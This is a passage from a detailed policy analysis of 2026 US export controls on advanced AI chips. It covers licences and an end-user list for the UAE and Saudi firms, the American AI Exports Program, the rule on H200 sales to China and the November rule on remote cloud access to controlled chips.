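| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight US companies | No stated limit | No stated limit |

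The last column compares the chips by their 16-bit speed. If Commerce was counting Nvidia's GB300 modules, which contain two processors each, the figures for G42 and Humain would double.

Without that doubling, each approval was larger than the 50,000 H100s the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a whole country for three years. Each was still within the 100,000 the rule would have allowed one accredited National operator at the end of 2025. G42 and Humain therefore got about as many chips as they might have through accreditation, the main difference being that the terms of accreditation were public.

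The approvals were small compared with the companies' plans. Humain had announced that it would acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips in a project with Elon Musk's company xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The 2025 approval covered about 6% of that number. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 megawatts for an American customer that Humain did not name. If the expansion uses GB300s, 84 megawatts is enough for roughly 35,000 to 45,000 processors, which could use up the 2025 approval.

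G42's plans are on a similar scale. It is building a one-gigawatt cluster, Stargate UAE, inside a planned five-gigawatt campus and expected the first 200 megawatts to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

### From licences to a list of names

The UAE's position changed on 10 July 2026. BIS removed the country from Country Group D:4, whose members need licences for controlled chips, and placed it in A:5 with close US partners. That alone would have opened the whole country to chip exports. BIS therefore kept a special licence requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of recipients, which it published in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

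- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an "entity-specific approval framework". It works much like the Validated End User list. The ultimate recipient and every end user must be approved entities, and the EAR's end-use controls still apply (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026).

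BIS attached no quantity limit, security standard or reporting duty to the list. The conditions of the 2025 licences do not automatically apply to chips received through the list, because they cover only goods shipped under those licences. Any security duties G42 has for chips it receives through the list must come from another agreement with the US government.

Other companies in the UAE can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on joining. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which can each block a VEU application, have no stated role in this decision. BIS gives no criteria for chips, though it says it will consider an applicant's compliance record when deciding who may use a related licence exception for military and other sensitive goods.

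G42 and Core42's authorisation expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. BIS did not define the term, so G42 might have to reincorporate in the United States, move its headquarters there or change its owners. Each of these would give the U.S. government a different degree of control. Reincorporation would make G42 easier to sue, fine and compel to produce records, but would not by itself change who owns the company or where its chips are.

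BIS expected the list to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, saving 25 hours and $950. Listed companies gained much more from being able to order without a limit and without waiting for a decision on each application.

### Who controls the hardware

G42 keeps its controlled chips in a "regulated technology environment", which it describes on its website as a secure computing framework developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. The company restricts entry to the site and access to its systems, screens staff, logs activity and separates regulated hardware from the rest. It says these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security measures. The company's own statement is a weaker assurance than the yearly outside assessment that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required.

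In a press release distributed by Medianet (2025), G42 described the environment as "approved under" Commerce and BIS guidelines. Commerce's statement that month did not mention it. By March 2026 the State Department was describing it as "already operational", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

G42 has also announced a "common operating picture", which would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The company intends to verify the chips' location and track their work with cryptographic records. In March the State Department still described G42 and its American partners as "exploring" the system.

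If tracking works, US officials could learn about a missing chip or an unexpected customer much sooner than they would from the half-yearly reports in the October 2024 scheme. That depends on who receives the data. G42 promises "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live feed or a meeting every few months. Tracking is more useful against smuggling than against a customer that lies about its owners, because that customer's chips would be in the right building doing paid work.

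Microsoft's case is simpler because it runs its own data centres in the UAE, can cut off a customer itself, and has to obey US orders as an American company. G42 operates the chips in its own environment, so its staff would have to carry out any shutdown.

| Question | Official US documents | Company statements and press reports |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips? | 35,000 GB300-equivalents each for G42 and Humain in 2025; no limit for the UAE list in 2026 | Microsoft's licensed totals; 500,000 a year for the UAE in a preliminary deal |
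| What security? | "Rigorous" requirements, without details | G42's outline of its controls |
| Who inspects? | BIS will "monitor compliance" | G42 plans channels for regulators |
| Who can shut the chips off? | Not stated | Not stated |

No public document appears to give American officials a right to enter G42's sites at short notice or to disable its chips remotely, though the unpublished conditions may do so. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and can stop further deliveries, which is a serious threat to a company that still has most of a five-gigawatt campus to fill. Stopping deliveries would not affect a model that a prohibited customer had already trained.

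### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The resulting American AI Exports Program approves packages from consortia of companies. Each package must cover hardware, data systems, AI models, cybersecurity and applications. An American company leads each consortium, and no member may be based in or controlled by a country of concern.

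The programme offers no exemption from licensing. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), an approved package can receive introductions to foreign governments, a place at official events, help in finding federal finance, and "prioritized review processes" for related licence applications. The notice states that approval does not guarantee a licence, and it does not change the EAR's review policies. Priority review might speed up a decision on an application subject to a presumption of denial, but the presumption would still apply.

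A consortium could not easily get more than this, because it need not name a buyer when it applies. Officials examine the sellers' ownership and compliance programme, whereas the main risk with AI chips lies with the company that will run them. The export programme therefore comes closer to the "gold card" for trusted exporters that BIS rejected in 2007, except that it does not grant the right to ship. Foreign companies can join, and in exceptional cases a foreign company may supply the largest share of the hardware layer, which includes cloud services, for its own country. A Gulf operator could in principle take part that way.

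The department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). In November it selected 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM (IANS, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*, 2026). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) also lists priority export reviews among the benefits. The department had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal, but announced the list about two months later than that timetable implied.

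A second route opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a particular foreign deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. Because the buyer is known, licensing officials could start checking the buyer much earlier, so this route may be more useful to a company building a data centre abroad.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, and want it to use the programme for economic statecraft. Priority in the licensing queue is a weak tool for that, because it matters most to companies whose applications would have succeeded without it and loses value as more consortia receive it.

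### Leverage and equal treatment

In negotiations, the US government can ask for terms that would look odd in a general rule. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres, and G42 has been told to become an American company or reapply. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador to Washington, credited the 2025 approval to "sustained engagement between both governments" in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said G42's monitoring plan could be "unprecedented", according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

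Approving chips in batches also preserves BIS's leverage over Humain, which still has to obtain about 94% of its planned chips. BIS gave up much of its leverage over G42 by setting no limit on licence-free purchases, although the April 2027 deadline restores some of it. The eight American companies' authorisations have no expiry date.

Some supporters of Gulf exports still want clearer terms. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the United States needs partners' data centres to stay ahead of China in total computing power. It also raises the idea of publishing the security and reporting requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the region. BIS could publish general standards, as it did in January 2025, without revealing details of a site's defences that would help attackers.

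Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports critics' fear that G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, giving China access to the chips without importing them. The list of end users gives only partial protection, because the EAR define an end user as somebody who receives and ultimately uses an item. A company that rents chips over a network therefore probably did not have to be on the list. G42's chief executive has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, so the risk depends largely on how foreign customers are screened.

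In one sentence of the July rule, BIS also promises to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. BIS gave no reason for this. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company with ties to President Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify. The investment does not prove that anyone traded chips for a favour, but BIS could answer that suspicion more easily if it had published criteria and shown how MGX met them.

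Officials have been open about some of the political reasons. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, as well as its efforts to prevent diversion. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the chips as a reward for the UAE's help in the war. Governments often favour their allies in trade, but if military support is one of the conditions, a data-centre operator elsewhere cannot earn the same treatment through better security.

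In November 2025, G42 and Humain received the same number of chips in the same announcement, with the same published wording on security. Eight months later, G42 could buy chips without a licence or a limit. Humain, in a country that remained in Country Group D:4, still needed a licence, although BIS has not said that its security was worse.

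## The January 2026 rule on H200-class sales to China

While the United States negotiated privately with Gulf companies, BIS published conditions for selling AI chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, an exporter that meets them can get case-by-case review of its licence application instead of a presumption of denial. Several conditions resemble the duties in the accreditation schemes, such as securing the site, screening customers and blocking certain remote users. But BIS grants the buyer no lasting status, so even if a Chinese cloud company keeps every promise, its supplier must certify everything again for the next order.

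President Trump had announced the change on 8 December 2025. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* describes it as a middle ground between opponents of all advanced chip exports and people who feared that restrictions would hand the market to Chinese competitors.

### Which chips qualify

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have both a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with its memory. It matters most for running a trained model, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer.

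| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

These figures come from the manufacturers' specifications. The H200 dates from 2023 and is a generation behind the B200, which belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell family.

BIS's summary of the rule adds that a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The binding text omits this condition, but its volume cap has a similar effect, because a chip with no American sales has a cap of zero.

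The new policy covers only China and Macau. An exporter still faces a presumption of denial if it neither supplies the certifications nor commits to submitting them before shipping.

### What the exporter certifies

The exporter must show that the Chinese order will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, so Nvidia could not hold up a Blackwell order from Texas to ship H200s to Shanghai. The exporter must also certify that chip factories will not divert capacity they would otherwise use for American customers. That is harder to establish because it depends on what the factories would have made instead.

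BIS also caps exports of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers have received for use in the United States. Under the binding text, volume is measured in total TPP, from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. The preamble describes the cap in number of products instead, but the two methods give the same result for a single model.

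If American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s, or about 15.8 billion TPP, exports to China can reach 7.9 billion TPP, or 500,000 chips. If exporters have already sent 300,000, they can send another 200,000. Each further 100,000 that American customers receive raises the cap by 50,000. The cap will stop growing once those customers move on to newer chips.

The cap applies to the whole Chinese market, not to individual buyers. By May 2026 BIS was issuing licences that each covered up to 75,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Running at 40% of peak speed, 75,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. That number of operations is the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models.

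An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It can test a sample of its own choosing to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that rely on it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

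The remaining certifications concern the buyer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or subject to certain US sanctions. The exporter also describes the physical security of the buyer's site and sends BIS the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures. BIS sets no minimum standard for either, though it did in its January 2025 terms for accredited data centres.

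### Buyers that rent out the chips

Several of the approved buyers are cloud companies. A buyer that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw computing capacity, has to do the following:

- describe the KYC procedures that will keep prohibited military, weapons-related and listed parties from using the chips remotely;
- name every intended remote user that is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there;
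- deny prohibited parties remote access to the chips, and also to any algorithm trained on them, whether directly or indirectly;
- refrain from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed on the licence, or without BIS's authorisation.

The exporter passes the descriptions and names to BIS. It must also verify the other commitments, through the buyer if necessary.

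Suppose a Beijing cloud company plans to rent H200s to a Shanghai start-up, a German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary, the Singapore office of a Chinese games company and a bank in Brazil. It must list the start-up and the carmaker's subsidiary because they are in China, and the Singapore office because its parent is in China. It does not have to list the Brazilian bank, but it must still make sure that the bank is not a prohibited party.

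The last two duties could apply broadly. Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. If a cloud company did this with a model trained on licensed H200s, it would be transferring the weights to people not on its licence, and the rule, read literally, requires it to ask BIS first. A company that offers a public chatbot trained on the chips would also have to keep the Chinese military from using it, and checking only the customers who rent its servers would not be enough.

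BIS does not explain how a provider should update its list of intended users after the sale. The rule requires their names with the application but, unlike the October 2024 accreditation scheme, does not require regular reports afterwards. BIS could require such reports as a condition of an individual licence.

### Through the United States, with a 25% tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Exports from Taiwan to China and resales within China still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America, have them tested and then ship them to China. BIS gives no separate reason for this limit, but it lets an American laboratory examine the chips and gives American customs officers access to each shipment.

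H200s imported into the United States for sale to China are also subject to a 25% tariff. A day after BIS announced the rule, Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), which imposed the tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips not intended for use in the United States, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The H200 falls within one of the technical ranges, which JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* gives as a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth above 4,500 gigabytes per second.

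Importers can often reclaim duty on goods that they later send abroad, but not the 25% duty on these chips, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*. If an H200 is worth $25,000 on entry, the importer pays $6,250. On a full licence for 75,000 chips, the duty is about $469 million.

JD Supra notes that in December, Trump had presented the payment as a 25% fee to the government for allowing the sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government collects the money when the chips enter the US. The government earns more when it approves more sales, which is an awkward incentive in a national security decision.

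### Many approvals, few deliveries

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000. These figures come from licence records that Representative Brian Mast released in November, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). To ship all the approved chips within the volume cap, exporters would need to have supplied American customers with about 1.76 million chips of the same models.

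The Chinese government held back most of the deliveries. In January it let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. By May the government was telling companies to wait, and none of the roughly ten buyers that BIS had cleared had received a chip. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong.

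Beijing began admitting limited numbers of H200s in August through its own case-by-case import licences. Most of the chips that the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. This left the buyers few places to put them, because the American rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres in countries such as Singapore. Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China.

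By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would cover about 96,000 chips, so those sales cannot have included most of the Hong Kong stock.

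The stockpile also shows a gap in the certifications, which describe security at the buyer's site but not at a warehouse along the way. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

### Can a seller vouch for a buyer in China?

In the rule, BIS said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, using whatever methods it considered appropriate. How well it can do this depends on where the evidence is.

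| Commitment | Who holds the evidence | How BIS could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance | Independent American laboratory | Read the test certificate or order another test |
| US orders and volume cap | Exporter | Compare sales and shipping records |
| Factory capacity | Exporter and its chipmaker | Review production plans, though the alternative use is partly a guess |
| Buyer's ownership and military links | Buyer, Chinese registries and intelligence agencies | Compare company records with intelligence |
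| Site security | Buyer | Visit the site, which depends on Chinese cooperation |
| Remote users and model transfers | Buyer | Examine customer records and activity logs in China |

BIS can most easily check the certifications that protect American supply and confirm the chips' performance. The certifications meant to keep the chips from the Chinese military are harder to check because they depend mainly on evidence in China.

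In November the New York Times reported that BIS had approved New Matrix, a company less than two years old, to assemble H200s into servers. Reporters found an empty office at its listed Beijing address, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). Chinese corporate records tied two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, an investment firm that the United States put on the Entity List in 2024. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur.

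None of this proves that either company diverted chips, and a young company may have moved. But the reporters found the problem by visiting the address and reading corporate records, which an exporter could also have done. An exporter that ignores such evidence takes a legal risk, and ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns of "certification risk" in its title. The risk is smaller for an exporter that makes reasonable checks but is still deceived into passing on false information.

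BIS replied that it reviews every application carefully for national security risks. It also cited $324 million in export penalties in 2025 and more than 90 enforcement officers hired in 2026. The new officers will help with investigations in the United States and third countries, but they do not give BIS a right to inspect server rooms in China.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD received approval for a combined 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total approved, although all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The rule, however, bars "military end users" as the EAR define them and does not mention the Pentagon's list. BIS could therefore approve Tencent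 without breaking the rule if it accepted that Tencent did not meet the definition and would not let military customers use the chips.

Better certificates might not have changed every decision. Kessler told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to two people cited by The Information, whose report Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If that is right, officials had found reasons to object but were overruled.

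The government's case for the rule depends only partly on trusting the buyers. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler argued that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". If Chinese developers keep building on American chips, the argument goes, Chinese chipmakers lose customers. The performance limits and the cap also reduce the damage if a buyer breaks its promises, because Chinese buyers receive an older chip and American customers get at least twice as many of those chips.

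This argument is weaker at the quantities BIS approved. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, and 879,000 of them are more than 17 times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to a friendly country such as India over three years. The commercial benefit also depends on Beijing letting companies buy the chips, and it mostly has not. Its import limits have so far kept both the gains and the security risk well below what the approvals allowed.

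Mast warned at a January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell to it freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Yet his AI OVERWATCH Act would write security requirements from the rule into law, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026). That would make the requirements harder for a later administration to drop, but it would not by itself help BIS monitor a buyer's servers.

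BIS can still punish a broken promise by refusing to approve the buyer's next order. But a Chinese company that has its 10,000 H200s has less reason to keep the promises it made to get them once it sees that Nvidia has stopped shipping more.

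## The November 2026 rule on remote access to controlled chips

A Chinese company that cannot import H200s can still rent chips in another country. Until November 2026, a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no US licence to rent such a company even chips it could not have bought. On 19 November, BIS brought an interim final rule into force to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre abroad if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau. They also need a licence to ship these chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the buyers' customers are.

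### Why renting was not exporting

In its advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It took the same view of hosted software, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An American company could let people abroad use a program on its server if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

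This approach suits software, where the main worry is that somebody will copy the program. AI chip customers want the calculations, which a rented chip performs as well as an owned one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot obtain the chips themselves.

BIS addressed the most dangerous uses first. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued a policy statement warning exporters that they might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover training a commercial chatbot for a Chinese company.

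The June 2026 guidance dealt with ownership. According to Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026), BIS explained that the headquarters test predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the agency's promise not to enforce that rule covered only destination-based controls in transactions that involved no company from a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy an H100 without a licence, but it could rent one from a nearby data centre.

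Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items over the internet or through a cloud service. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and the President's signature. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the bill partly to a perceived gap in BIS's powers, which the newer chip controls had exposed. The Senate version is sponsored by Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

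With those powers, BIS could require a licence for the service itself. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, tells cloud companies to expect more work verifying customers and documenting individual transactions. The government based the November rule on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the existing controls, rather than on the bill. It therefore had to fit cloud computing into rules about moving goods.

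### A licence for the chips, triggered by the customer

The new section 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers controlled chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to or for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The section covers the chips, servers containing them, other products that reach the same performance, and related software and technology. Morrison Foerster notes that it does not cover high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory beside an AI processor) as a separate product.

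The licence requirement applies to the hardware, so neither a provider nor its Chinese customer needs a licence for the sale of computing time.

A control on shipments alone would have been easy to avoid, because a provider might sign its first Chinese customer long after the chips arrived. BIS therefore relied on the EAR's concept of an in-country transfer, which includes changing an item's end use within the same country. If a provider in Japan starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Shanghai developer, it makes a transfer even though the servers do not move. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to those who had no part in the original export, so it also covers a company that bought its servers second-hand.

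The rule lets BIS control much of the foreign cloud business without declaring that computing is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

The method leaves a gap inside the United States. If a provider installs American chips in Texas and rents them to a Chinese company, nobody has exported the chips, so section 744.24 does not apply. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that case, since the Institute for Security and Technology says it aims to bring some foreign access to US-hosted computing under export controls. The gap is less serious because American officials can investigate a provider in Texas much more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese company gets the same computing power from either.

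The examples below illustrate how the rule's two licence requirements overlap. In each row, a supplier wants to deliver 2,000 H100s to a data centre that will rent all of them to one customer.

| Data centre | Customer | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | Yes | No |
| US company in Malaysia | Malaysian bank | No, subject to reporting | No |
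| US company in Malaysia | Chinese AI developer | No, subject to reporting | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese AI developer | No | Yes |
| German company in Germany | Chinese shopping app, for product recommendations | No | No |
| US company in Texas | Chinese AI developer | No | No, because there is no export |

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the first part of the rule as a restriction on data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. That description is too narrow, as the German examples show. Under section 744.24, the data centre can be in any foreign country, and whether the control applies depends on where the customer is headquartered.

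### Twelve million TPP

Computing power is "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. At four servers to a rack, these servers would fill 24 racks and draw roughly a megawatt, a small part of a modern data centre. The 100-server order from Texas to Malaysia would exceed the limit by about 5% if the operator rented all the servers to one Chinese company.

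Newer hardware reaches the limit in much less space.

| Hardware | TPP | Amount needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 per chip | About 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 per chip | 334 chips, or 42 eight-chip servers |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 processors | About 4.3 million per rack | Three racks |

The GB300 figure comes from Nvidia's specification for the whole rack, about 1,080,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, again without the doubled rate for sparse calculations. The limit will apply to smaller and smaller installations as chips improve, because BIS fixed it in TPP.

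BIS set the limit low compared with its earlier ones. Based on the figures in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, it is about 1.5% of what the AI Diffusion Rule allocated to each tier 2 country, and less than half of what one small buyer could have imported in a year without a licence.

At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for the most advanced models. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that fully training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. A customer with 760 chips could do that much training in about five months. The limit therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting the large clusters that leading developers use, but still lets them train a capable smaller model.

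The rule also covers more kinds of work than the AI Diffusion Rule, which let accredited providers rent chips to Chinese companies for running trained models. In November 2026, BIS said the new rule's purpose was to control computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The rule now covers a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s abroad just to answer users' questions.

TPP measures speed, so the limit does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. Read literally, it treats a customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend like one who rents them for a year, although the year-long customer can do about 180 times as much work. A limit on speed is easier to apply than one on total computation, because a provider can count the chips it has assigned to a customer before the work begins. It suits fixed contracts better than cloud services that add chips automatically when demand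 rises, since a customer could exceed the limit for an hour without anyone approving it.

### Adding up sites and customers

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked sites. If it rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Johor and another 500 in Singapore, each site has about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the control applies.

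Morrison Foerster advises providers with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves D:5 customers from the rest. This is a sensible way to comply, but it also shows how a provider could stay under the limit by keeping sites separate. Separation makes training much harder, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly. It is less of a problem for running a finished model, since each site can keep its own copy and answer different users.

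Renting from unrelated providers would be simpler still. The limit applies to one data centre or linked group, so a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five independent companies, for a total of 3,500. Each provider would see only its own contract, so BIS would need to compare customer records from different providers to detect this. The AI Diffusion Rule's training limit had the same problem.

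The rule is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at the same site. BIS's preamble refers to computing power provided to "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, whereas BIS's summary and Morrison Foerster's account refer to "companies". A provider with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s is far below the limit if BIS counts each customer separately, but above it if BIS adds them together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up computing power among the main subjects industry should consider commenting on.

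### Whom the control reaches

Whether the rule covers a customer depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It therefore covers a Chinese games company's Singapore office but not a German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary. The January 2026 rule on H200s is stricter on this point, since it requires Chinese cloud companies to name remote users who are merely located in China.

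A company could move its headquarters out of China and keep the same engineers and investors. BIS tells data centres and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in a D:5 country or Macau. This should help them find a hidden parent company, but it does not obviously help with a company that has really moved its headquarters, or one whose Chinese shareholders each hold a small stake.

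The control also covers indirect access. If a Singapore reseller rents 2,000 chips from a data centre and gives a Beijing developer access to them, the data centre is still providing computing power to the developer. The words "to or for" also seem to cover a contractor from another country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. In both cases the data centre has to check who the computing power is for, as well as who pays for it. In the October 2024 accreditation scheme, BIS asked for customer lists without defining "customer", which left open whether data centres had to check this.

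A chipmaker or server company needs a licence only if it knows of the prohibited use when it makes the sale. The EAR treat awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier cannot ignore a customer's public announcement of a large contract with a Chinese developer. But if a new operator has no tenants yet and gives credible answers about its plans, the supplier may reasonably ship without a licence. After the chips ship, the operator is best placed to learn who is using them, and the control on later changes of use puts the duty on the operator.

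This division of labour makes sense, but American officials have less power over the operator than over the supplier, because a foreign operator may have no staff or assets in the United States. Its strongest reason to report a new Chinese customer is that it wants to buy more American chips. That desire was also BIS's main leverage over accredited companies.

The EAR normally exclude foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled US content, under the *de minimis* rule. BIS has also removed this exclusion when there is knowledge of a prohibited use under section 744.24. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the controls still apply to US items built into a larger foreign-made system.

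### Review and the 90-day term

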